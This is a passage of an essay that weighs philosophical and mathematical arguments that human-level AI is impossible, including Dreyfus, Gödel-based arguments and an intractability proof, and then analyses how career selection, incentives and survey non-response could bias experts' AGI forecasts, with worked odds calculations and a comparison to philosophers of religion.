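The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the Dartmouth conjecture that intelligence can be described precisely. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people do not act intelligently by following rules, even unconscious ones. A rule does not fully specify when it applies. For example, a robot host might have a rule to close the window when a guest mentions the cold, but the rule fails if the guest is praising how cold the wine cellar is. Any revised rule will have its own exceptions, and so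 will a rule for handling exceptions.

Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they already understand their situation. Their bodies, needs and shared way of life form a background against which some things stand out as relevant. He thought it was a mistake to treat this background as a long list of facts that a programmer could eventually type in. Expert skill is similar, in that a good chess player usually sees a promising move without working through a list of instructions.

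Dreyfus's doubts about hand-written rules have held up well. Chalmers, who thinks AI is eventually possible, also doubts that anyone will get there by writing the program directly. But a neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down its rules. Chalmers makes the more general reply that Dreyfus denied only that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. If so, people could try to build one.

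If Dreyfus's argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that the methods of 1972 would not produce general intelligence. Someone who shares his emphasis on bodies and needs can still say that a network trained on text lacks the background that matters. This would be a reason to build robots that learn by acting in the world, and showing that no such robot could succeed would take a further argument.

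Learning does not obviously solve what philosophers call the frame problem. When something happens, a person has to work out which of their beliefs it affects, and almost anything could be relevant. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this problem might defeat any computer. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such doubts by the kind of limit they involve. A task might be impossible for any computer, possible but far too slow, or fast enough but too hard to learn from a realistic amount of data. A particular kind of model might also lack the capacity for it, or the task might not be a matter of computation at all. Guerzhoy places Fodor among those who say the task *may* be too slow, because the frame problem is intractable in its general form. But nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. They constantly overlook relevant facts, and a machine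 could do as well as they do while overlooking some too.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check every proof. For any formal system that is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually labelled G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and Gödel showed that the system would then also prove a contradiction. Since the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

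The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a G that it can't prove. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true. Since the same argument applies to any computer, Lucas concluded that no computer is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. He added that if mathematical insight is not computation, it must come from a physical process in the brain that no computation can reproduce, and he thought this process probably involved quantum effects.

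The best reply is that a person who follows Gödel's proof learns only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. The system can't prove its own consistency, so the person has an advantage only if they know that it is consistent. Mathematicians may know this about a small system they understand well. But a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove would be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think the mathematician could tell that it was consistent. Mathematicians make mistakes, and they can't prove that their own reasoning is free of contradiction. For all anyone knows, each of them has their own equivalent of G, a true statement they can't prove. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a version of this reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

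Chalmers adds that Penrose's conclusion, even if correct, would not rule out artificial intelligence. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses a special quantum process, so people might build a device that does the same. Guerzhoy also notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be computation in a broader sense than the one that applies to ordinary computers.

Lucas's version, if it worked, would show that an artificial mind is impossible in principle, at least for any computer. Penrose's would support only the claim that present methods will not produce one, though the hardware and the physics would have to change as well as the software. Neither has much to do with HLMI as the surveyors define it, because no profession requires anyone to prove the Gödel sentence of their own mind. Penrose would answer that everyday understanding depends on the same insight, but Gödel's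 theorem doesn't show that.

### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that general intelligence cannot be engineered, and they still held that view in 2026. Saba (2022), reviewing the book, thought it made perhaps the strongest argument yet against artificial general intelligence.

The computer scientist William Rapaport did not find it convincing, but his summary is a useful guide to how it works. As Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

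1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the system that produces it in humans.
3. To emulate that system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can produce such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in the sense used here, depends on context, never settles down, needs a constant flow of energy and magnifies tiny differences. Simon (2023) gives the weather and the stock market as examples. The solar system is complicated but not complex, because its planets follow the same equations year after year, so astronomers can predict eclipses. Simon also explains why, on this argument, neither of the obvious routes to AI works. Learning from data gives only an approximation, which soon fails in a world that keeps changing, and emulating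 the brain directly fails because the brain is itself a complex system.

Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a practical impossibility and described it as a mathematical one. They write repeatedly of what no *known* or *existing* mathematics can do. To show mathematical impossibility, they would also have to prove that nobody will ever invent a suitable kind of mathematics, and they don't. They answer that people's mathematical abilities extend only to regular patterns, and that this limit probably comes from human biology. That still supports only the claim that general intelligence is beyond human researchers, which is weaker than the "never" in the book's title.

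Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to have the reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that crashed less often than they do would be good enough. Similarly, human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere inside it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. In their view, people can't model *any* complex system well enough, not even a parrot that finds food in a new situation without trial and error.

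This reply doesn't explain how people deal with the weather, the stock market and other people without a reliable model of any of them. If a person can cope without such models, it is not clear why a machine would need them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people have no such models, but say that people cope because they are complex systems themselves. They say an engineered machine can never be a complex system, because engineers have to design it from a model that predicts what it will do.

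The argument then depends on whether engineers need a predictive model of what they build. They need one for a bridge, but they make a neural network by designing a training procedure, running it, and testing the result. They can't calculate in advance how the trained network will answer a question, and its answers often surprise them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that engineers have no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres and have to rely on tests. If testing can replace a model in that case, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it could never do so for intelligence. Their reason for doubt is that a test covers a limited number of situations, while the world keeps producing new ones. That is a serious worry about how far to trust such a machine, but people are also tested in a limited number of situations before they get a driving licence.

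The comparison with weather models also applies here. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will ever predict what a particular brain will do next year, but a machine doesn't need to predict that to do people's work.

### The proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to settle the question with a theorem. Their engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to learn human-like behaviour from examples, and they call her problem AI-by-Learning. Guerzhoy reproduces the formal statement:

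*Given* a way of sampling from a distribution D, and a whole number K, *find* a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Each example drawn from D pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in s, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. n measures how long a description of a situation can be. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

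That is a very low bar. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a human might show 10 of them in each situation, a random guess is right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the required margin is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs an algorithm that is right 1.01% of the time, and she does not have to find one on every attempt.

van Rooij and colleagues make several assumptions in her favour. As well as granting that cognition is computation and giving her perfect data, they let her use every possible learning method at no cost. The class of algorithms she searches must be at least as expressive as simple neural networks, which rules out only trivial ones. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues regard whatever difficulty remains as a minimum for them.

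The proof links her problem to Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. In that problem, one receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers and must determine whether some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours. If a perfect program existed, her method would find a program that beat chance by a measurable margin. Otherwise, the program it found could not beat chance, because no short program could. Testing that program on new samples would show which case was true, so her method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is NP-hard, van Rooij and colleagues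 conclude that she has no such method.

They conclude from this that anything engineers build within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that the performance of current systems will not scale up to a human level. If the proof succeeded, it would support "not soon" and, at least for researchers who rely on learning from human behaviour, "beyond human researchers". It would not support "impossible in principle". This distinction is easily lost. The Dutch trade magazine Computable, for example, covered the paper and reported van Rooij as calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible".

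Guerzhoy objects to this step, where D changes meaning from the distribution of human behaviour to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The samples from Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with human behaviour, so a method that learned only from human behaviour might fail on them completely. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

The proof does show that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this kind, but computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s. As with ImageNet, the same reasoning would rule out an easy task, learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness. Guerzhoy's objection also undermines the claim about a minimum difficulty. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution may make it much harder.

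Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. One way is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand, and no learner could predict the result without the secret key. But people can't guess a secret key either, so the hard part would have to be something that matters. A repaired proof would also have to account for real learning methods' built-in biases towards certain patterns. The networks that first succeeded at recognising photographs had a design suited to images, and would do badly on arbitrary data. Nobody has ruled out a design that suits human behaviour in the same way.

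The question remains unsettled. Van Rooij has repeated the warning to psychologists, again relying on the 2024 proof. Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. In his other 2026 paper, Guerzhoy examined a common assumption in such arguments, that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. If that is true, and if producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem for any physical process, then the appearance of such creatures on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event, which people notice only because they are the result. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption about NP-hard problems than believe that something so unlikely happened.

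Shulman and Bostrom considered the same fluke for evolution, and the evidence from octopuses and from timing counts against some versions of it. But Guerzhoy's dilemma is a weak objection to van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem is about learning from recorded behaviour, and evolution did not learn from recordings of humans. "Intractable" also describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, whereas evolution had to succeed at only one size. Guerzhoy's original objection is stronger. The theorem gives no reason to answer "never" until someone shows that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

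### What the results of 2026 change

Some claims about what machines can't do now look wrong. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Barry Smith granted that machine learning can beat people in confined settings governed entirely by rules, but he denied that it could therefore discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as human brains do every day.

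ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests a small version of that ability. Players enter unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments, but the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best AI score at release as about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. The model scored 99.9% with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information. The lower score is the fairer comparison with the March result.

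A machine can therefore discover rules that nobody has told it, at least in a small world. Smith could fairly answer that a game is still a confined setting governed by rules, not an open environment, even if the player doesn't know the rules. But the objection now has to rest on the difference between small worlds and large ones, rather than between following rules and discovering them.

Landgrebe and Smith have also said that a program such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, can't find new solutions to problems it has not met before. This may be true of AlphaGo, but a general claim that computers can't do this is hard to reconcile with results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5%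 when Epoch launched the collection in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch corrected the collection between the two tests and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. The result is also evidence against a popular version of Penrose's view, that hard mathematics requires an insight that computers lack. It doesn't show that a machine can decide which mathematical questions are worth asking, because the collection supplies the questions.

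None of this refutes the arguments in principle, because they concern all the tasks that people can do, or all sizes of a problem, and a benchmark contains only some. A computer could solve every problem any mathematician ever sets, and by Gödel's theorem there would still be a sentence it could not prove. Van Rooij and colleagues make a claim about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, and a score on a fixed set of problems can't measure growth without limit. Landgrebe and Smith can object that any test leaves out situations that occur in the world. A non-physical part of the mind, if there is one, might be needed for something nobody has tested.

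Machines' successes can still expose a mistake in an argument, as image recognition did for the intractability proof, though the conclusion might be true for other reasons. Failures are even weaker evidence about what is possible. In March 2026 someone could have cited a score of 0.5% as a sign that machines would never discover rules for themselves, but within six months that prediction would have looked wrong.

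Benchmarks are most relevant to doubts about present methods, such as those of the researchers who told the AAAI in 2025 that scaling would probably not be enough. But high scores on two kinds of task do not show how well a system would do the other things people do. And when a new model succeeds, its makers may have changed the methods as well as the scale, in which case the doubters could still have been right about the old methods.

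If a machine did roughly everything that people can do, those who argue that general intelligence is impossible in principle would have to find the false premise in their argument or say that the machine was only imitating intelligence. They could say the latter indefinitely, but it would not support the claim that HLMI will never be built, because whether a machine counts as HLMI depends only on the work it can do. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone has proved it possible.

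## How entry into the field shapes what specialists believe

People who accept an argument that general intelligence can't be engineered are unlikely to spend a career trying to build it, so a survey of the field will reach few of them. If few specialists answer "never", that may be partly because of what they have learned and partly because of who chose to enter the field.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how self-selection could skew specialists' forecasts toward earlier dates. A person's view of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI, and partly on what they already knew or felt, such as general optimism or a reading of the history of technology. People who start out optimistic are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to go into AGI. Specialists would then give earlier dates than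 randomly chosen people who had been taught everything the specialists know.

Nobody can survey outsiders who know as much as the specialists, because hardly anyone learns a field thoroughly without joining it. The effect of who enters the field also depends on how researchers make their forecasts. If they all used one fixed procedure, their dispositions would make no difference, but AI Impacts thinks that forecasts about AI rely heavily on personal judgement.

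### The odds rule

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of people who hold a view divided by the number who don't. If 20% of people hold a view, its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.

Let p be the share of equally informed people who think AGI is impossible. Suppose that a fraction a of them enter the field, and a fraction b of everyone else. Out of N people, pNa sceptics enter and (1 − p)Nb others do. Dividing the first number by the second gives

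odds among entrants = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

The odds of a view among people entering the field equal its odds among equally informed people, multiplied by how many times as likely its holders are to enter as people who don't hold it.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people know enough to judge whether AGI is possible, and 200 of them think it is impossible. If 10% of the other 800 enter the field but only 2% of the sceptics do, the entrants are 80 non-sceptics and 4 sceptics. The sceptics' share falls from 20% of the informed group to 4.8% of the entrants, although nobody has changed their mind.

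The table gives the share of sceptics among entrants for other invented values.

| Sceptics' entry rate, relative to others | If 20% of informed people are sceptics | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 50% |
| One half | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| One fifth | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| One twentieth | 1.2% | 4.8% |

A field in which 4.8% of specialists are sceptics could have drawn on a population where one person in five was a sceptic, or on one where half were. We therefore can't infer what informed people in general would think from a survey result such as Müller and Bostrom's 4.1% unless we also know something about who enters the field.

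The rule applies again at each later stage. If sceptics enter AI at half the usual rate and then move into AGI at a fifth of the usual rate, their share falls from 20% to 2.4%. Sceptics who join may also leave sooner, which would lower their share further.

Learning can undo some of this. Suppose 5% of the 80 optimistic entrants become convinced, after some years of work, that AGI is impossible. That adds 4 sceptics and doubles the sceptics' share to 9.5%. When one side starts with a large majority, converting a small fraction of it can change the result as much as converting the entire minority.

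The strength of the selection should depend on the kind of specialist. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has an obvious reason not to become an AGI researcher, but could still work on machine translation or medical imaging. Sceptics therefore probably enter AI research as a whole at a rate much closer to that of other people. Selection is thus a less convincing explanation for results such as the 3.9% in the Cybernews survey, whose respondents had contributed to AI papers of any kind.

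### The effect on dates

Selection can also make a field's forecasts earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that equally informed people would give dates averaging 2070, and that differences in disposition spread those dates in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. About two thirds of the dates would fall between 2050 and 2090. If only the most optimistic tenth enter the field, their average date is 1.755 standard deviations, or about 35 years, earlier than 2070, which puts the field's average at about 2035.

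Real people choose careers for many other reasons, including talent, money and a good teacher. Suppose the tenth who enter the field are those most inclined to, and that this inclination has a correlation of only 0.3 with optimism about AI. The field's average date then shifts by 0.3 × 1.755 × 20, or about 10 years, to about 2060.

The correlation matters more here than how selective the field is. If one person in a hundred entered, the shift would rise from 35 years to 53 with perfect correlation, and from about 10 to 16 with a correlation of 0.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI. Real forecasts also don't follow a bell curve, because some people give very late dates, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how large the effect of selection could be. Selection could plausibly shift specialists' forecasts by a decade or more, even if nobody reasoned badly after joining the field.

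### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts looked for signs of the effect in a collection of published predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, had assembled. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the analysts sorted the people who made them into four groups. They converted each statement into the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For statements made since 2000, the medians were:

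- 2031 for futurists
- 2033 for AGI researchers
- 2051 for other AI researchers
- 2101 for everyone else

The median forecast among AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median among other AI researchers. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

We would expect these differences if optimists chose AI and the greatest optimists chose AGI, but the samples are tiny. AI Impacts counts 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. With six statements, the median lies between the third and the fourth, so a different pair of people in the middle could have moved the median of 2101 by decades. The statements also span at least 12 years, and people chose to publish them. Someone who predicts a striking date has more reason to do so.

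AI Impacts infers that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' forecasts, which are about two decades between AGI researchers and AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and others. Part of each gap should come from the people left behind, who are a little too pessimistic on average once the optimists have gone, but that part is small when the group left behind is large. In the example where the most optimistic tenth enter the field, their average forecast is 35 years earlier than the overall average, and that of the other nine tenths is only 4 years later.

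The upper limit is less certain. It assumes that almost nothing makes AGI researchers give later dates, yet AI Impacts allows that expertise could work in either direction. If people who try to build general intelligence discover how hard it is, that knowledge makes their dates later and offsets part of the selection effect. A selection effect of 30 years, offset by 12 years in this way, would also leave a gap of 18 years. Two decades is a reasonable guess at the size of the bias, but the bias could be larger, or close to zero if AGI researchers simply know more.

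Even a large difference between groups doesn't bias a survey that samples each group in proportion to its size. But AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of them at AGI researchers in particular.

### Whether specialists learned it or arrived believing it

AGI researchers may instead give earlier dates because they know things that others don't, having read the designs and seen which problems were solved. The futurists don't fit this explanation well, since they gave equally early dates without necessarily having any technical training, but there were only six of them.

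A researcher would need to follow the same people over time to separate the effects of knowledge and selection. If knowledge explains the gap, students should start with the same views as everyone else and move towards the specialists' views as they learn. If selection explains it, those who later specialise should already differ before training, and training should change their views little. A compulsory AI course would be a particularly good test because its students would not have chosen the subject.

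People leaving the field can also change the balance of opinion within it. A department could become more optimistic every year without persuading anyone, if its doubters kept resigning. Surveyors who questioned only current members would mistake this for learning. They would also have to ask former members what they believed when they left, and whether they left because of it. The large surveys of AI researchers record what people believe now, which is not enough to show whether opinion shifted through persuasion or departures.

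Neuroscientists and statisticians offer another comparison, because they know a good deal that bears on general intelligence but have not staked their careers on building it. AI Impacts mentions, without having examined it closely, a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers. That counts a little against both explanations. Neighbouring fields aren't neutral either, because if the cognitive scientists who are most hopeful about AI move into it, the ones who stay will be more doubtful than average.

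Forecasters come closer to being outsiders who have studied the subject. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. Learning about AI may explain the earlier date, but so may the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts, which led many people to expect AGI sooner. Samotsvety's members also presumably studied AI because it already seemed important to them.

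### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion has the same problem, and researchers there have asked specialists why they joined and how their beliefs changed. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, compares three earlier surveys, including David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers Survey and one she conducted with Johan De Smedt. The last column below applies the odds rule to her figures. It gives the rate at which theists would have to enter the specialism, relative to other philosophers, for selection to explain the whole difference.

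| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Relative entry rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | About 20 times |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% | About 9 times |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 60.5% | 15% | About 9 times |

Those rates are high but not absurd. An atheist may see little point in spending decades on arguments about a God they don't believe in. De Cruz suggests that believers find philosophy of religion relevant much as people who play sports find the philosophy of sport relevant.

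For her study she recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and blogs, asked them open questions, and analysed 139 replies. Religious upbringing, identity or experience was mentioned by 43.9% as a reason for specialising, philosophical interest by a third, and education by a fifth. Only 10 people, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. Respondents may well have understated influences that philosophers find embarrassing, so the share drawn in by religion is probably higher than 43.9%. This is good evidence that many specialists already held the belief that now distinguishes them when they entered the field.

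De Cruz also asked respondents whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. So 86 of these 118 people started as believers and 85 ended as theists, which leaves the majority in the field about the size it would have been if nobody had changed their mind.

A stronger claim is that studying the arguments leads people away from theism. The blogger Jonathan Pearce quotes an argument of this kind by Adriano Mannino in *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*. Mannino used earlier figures from De Cruz, in which 11.8% of respondents had moved to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% to theism. He concluded that selection explains the theist majority, and that the direction of change counts against the idea that expertise favours theism.

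But Mannino compared shares of the whole sample, and most of the sample began as believers, so far more people could lose belief than gain it. In De Cruz's later figures, 12 of the 86 who started as believers gave up their belief (14%), while 11 of the 32 who started as non-believers became theists (34%). Slightly more people lost belief than gained it, but non-believers were more than twice as likely to change. At those rates, a field that began with equal numbers of each would have ended up about 60% theist.

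The rates don't prove that the arguments favour theism, either. Someone in a mostly Christian field may change their mind because of their colleagues. People who lose their faith may also lose interest in the subject and leave, in which case De Cruz could not have reached them. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before specialising. Another figure supports Mannino better because it compares rates. Of the theists, 33.7% said that philosophy had tempered their beliefs, compared with 10.3% of the atheists.

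The case for selection has a gap too. Many philosophers in other fields may also have grown up religious and later stopped believing. If so, philosophers of religion could differ from them partly because they kept their faith, not only because believers chose the subject. Checking this would require asking the other philosophers what they used to believe. Given what people said about their motives, believers choosing the field probably explains much of the majority, but the effect of studying the subject remains unclear.

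*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* defends the specialists, arguing that philosophers of religion have studied the arguments for God's existence more deeply than anyone else, while a leading philosopher of language may have spent little or no time on them. It grants that believers are more likely to choose philosophy of religion, but adds that selection also affects philosophy as a whole. If students find philosophy hostile to religion, believers will stay away and the profession will become more secular with each generation. The same caution applies to any comparison of AI researchers with their critics, since a low share of believers in AGI in another academic group may also reflect who joined it.

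Among AI researchers, those working on AGI most resemble philosophers of religion, because they chose a subject that makes little sense to study if you reject its central claim. Most AI researchers do work that doesn't depend on whether general intelligence is possible. AI researchers also get more correction from their work than philosophers of religion do, because a program can fail whatever its author hoped, and no argument for God's existence has been tested that way. They should therefore be able to learn more from their work, at least about present methods.

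De Cruz does not think selection alone should make individual philosophers doubt their conclusions, because wanting to study a subject doesn't make anyone worse at it. She worries more that a field of similar people will never consider some options. In philosophy of religion, most work deals with Christian theism or scientific naturalism, and very little with polytheism or Jain beliefs. AI may have a milder version of this problem. Dreyfus, Lucas and Penrose all argued against the possibility of AGI from outside the field, and researchers who rarely meet a colleague who thinks AGI is impossible have little reason to work through the arguments for that view.

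### Money and careers

Incentives can make specialists optimistic even if beliefs don't affect who enters the field. A company could recruit AI researchers by lottery from all informed people, so that their views were representative at the start, and then pay them partly in shares that would be worth a fortune if AGI arrived soon. Some might come to believe in early dates because they wanted them to be true, and others might keep their doubts to themselves. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking and self-serving bias, separately from selection, as possible causes of the gap between groups.

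Academics have career incentives too. A researcher who has promised a funder progress towards general intelligence can't easily announce that it is impossible. But a researcher whose university can't afford much computing power might prefer to think that scaling will fail, and someone who has published a book arguing that AGI will never be built has a reputation to protect. So incentives don't always favour optimism, although far more money depends on AGI arriving than on it not arriving.

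Philosophy of religion offers another comparison. Three in ten of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, where losing one's faith could be awkward or worse, though some said the affiliation made little difference in practice. Loyalty to a side can create similar pressure without a financial stake. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, point out that a theist could consistently accept that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God and still think other evidence outweighs it. They say philosophers of religion almost never make such concessions.

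High enough salaries in AI can also weaken selection by belief, because they attract people who don't care whether general intelligence is possible, including some who think it isn't. In the earlier example, if better pay raised the sceptics' relative entry rate from one fifth to one half, their share of the field would rise from 4.8% to 11.1%. But they would have a financial reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The share of specialists who express optimism could therefore grow because of incentives, even while selection by belief weakened.

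Anonymous surveys remove most of the reason to hide doubts from an employer, but people who have talked themselves out of their doubts will give the same answer in private. A better test would be to question the same researchers before and after they sell their shares or move to a job that doesn't depend on AGI. If they then predicted a later date for AGI without new technical evidence, incentives would be the likely cause, because selection into the field can't explain a change in someone who had already joined.

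## Who answers the surveys and who declines

Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's best-known critics, declined to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although he had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference whose participants they were polling. He told them he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire" and thought the exercise was a waste of time. In his view, any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI. He could have recorded this view by ticking "never" at all three probability marks and "no method will ever contribute", but because he declined, the results do not include it.

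Non-response bias arises when people decline a survey because of what they think about AI. Those who decline because they are busy distort the results little, since they presumably hold a range of views. Müller and Bostrom expected this bias, and in their letter to the most-cited authors they urged recipients to reply even if they found the exercise futile or misguided. They also wrote that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have put off recipients who had those doubts.

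| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median date for an even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference (PT-AI) | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Most-cited authors (TOP100) | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Greek AI association (EETN) | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The AGI and PT-AI groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Most people in the other two groups probably didn't. Müller and Bostrom could reach the Greek association only through its mailing list, which may have lowered its response rate further. (A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them one questionnaire but counted the reply once for each group, so slightly fewer than 170 people answered.)

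The AGI group made up 20% of those invited and 42% of the replies, while the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and 15% of the replies. Weighting each group's average by the number of people invited easily corrects this imbalance, and moves the mean date for an even chance of HLMI from 2081 to 2087. But weighting doesn't help if the people who replied differ from those in their own group who didn't.

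Müller and Bostrom checked whether non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than respondents did. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The one from PT-AI gave a date for an even chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than the group's median, though a little earlier than its mean. The two from the most-cited group gave dates earlier than both their group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom concluded that there was no support for the worry about later dates, but they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence.

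Müller and Bostrom's follow-up with non-respondents drew only three replies, too few to rule out that many non-respondents would have answered "never". Even if half of them would have, three picked at random would all give dates one time in eight. The three who replied also probably had the weakest objections, and the other 25 people contacted stayed silent. The follow-up left out the Greek association, which accounts for 224 of the 379 missing replies, because Müller and Bostrom could not tell which of its members had answered.

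The figures in the table are a little more reassuring. Müller and Bostrom considered the Greek association very similar to the most-cited authors. If people who expect a long wait tend not to reply, the Greek association, with a 10% response rate, should have lost more of them than the most-cited authors, with 29%, and its median should be earlier. But both medians are 2050. This is weak evidence because each group had fewer than 30 replies, and it concerns the dates people give more than whether they answer "never".

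### How much non-response can change a percentage

The size of the bias in any average follows from a short formula:

bias = (1 − r) × (m_R − m_N)

Here r is the response rate, m_R is the average among respondents and m_N is the average everyone else would have given. The percentage who answer "never" is also an average, if each "never" counts as 1 and every other answer as 0.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 69% of the people invited did not respond, so 1 − r is 0.69. Suppose that 10% of them would have answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of existing, compared with 4.1% of the respondents. The bias would be 0.69 × (4.1 − 10), or about −4 percentage points, and the true share among everyone invited would be about 8%.

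The error caused by non-response is the share of people who decline multiplied by the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' average answers. A surveyor always knows the response rate but almost never knows that difference. A survey with a 90% response rate is off by 2 points if the two groups differ by 20 points, while one with a 15% response rate is off by 1.7 points if they differ by 2.

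Without assuming anything about how non-respondents differ from respondents, we can only say that between 1.3% and 70.3% of those invited would have ticked "never" at the 50% mark. Seven respondents did. If none of the 379 non-respondents would have, the share is 7 out of 549, or 1.3%. If all of them would have, it is 386 out of 549, or 70.3%.

The odds rule from the last section gives a more useful range, because it also applies to who answers a survey. Among respondents, the odds of "never" are 7 to 163. If sceptics replied at half the rate of everyone else, the odds among all invitees are twice as high, 14 to 163, or a share of 7.9%.

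| Sceptics' response rate, relative to others | "Never" at the 50% mark among everyone invited |
|---|---|
| The same | 4.1% |
| One half | 7.9% |
| One third | 11.4% |
| One sixth | 20.5% |
| One sixteenth | 40.7% |

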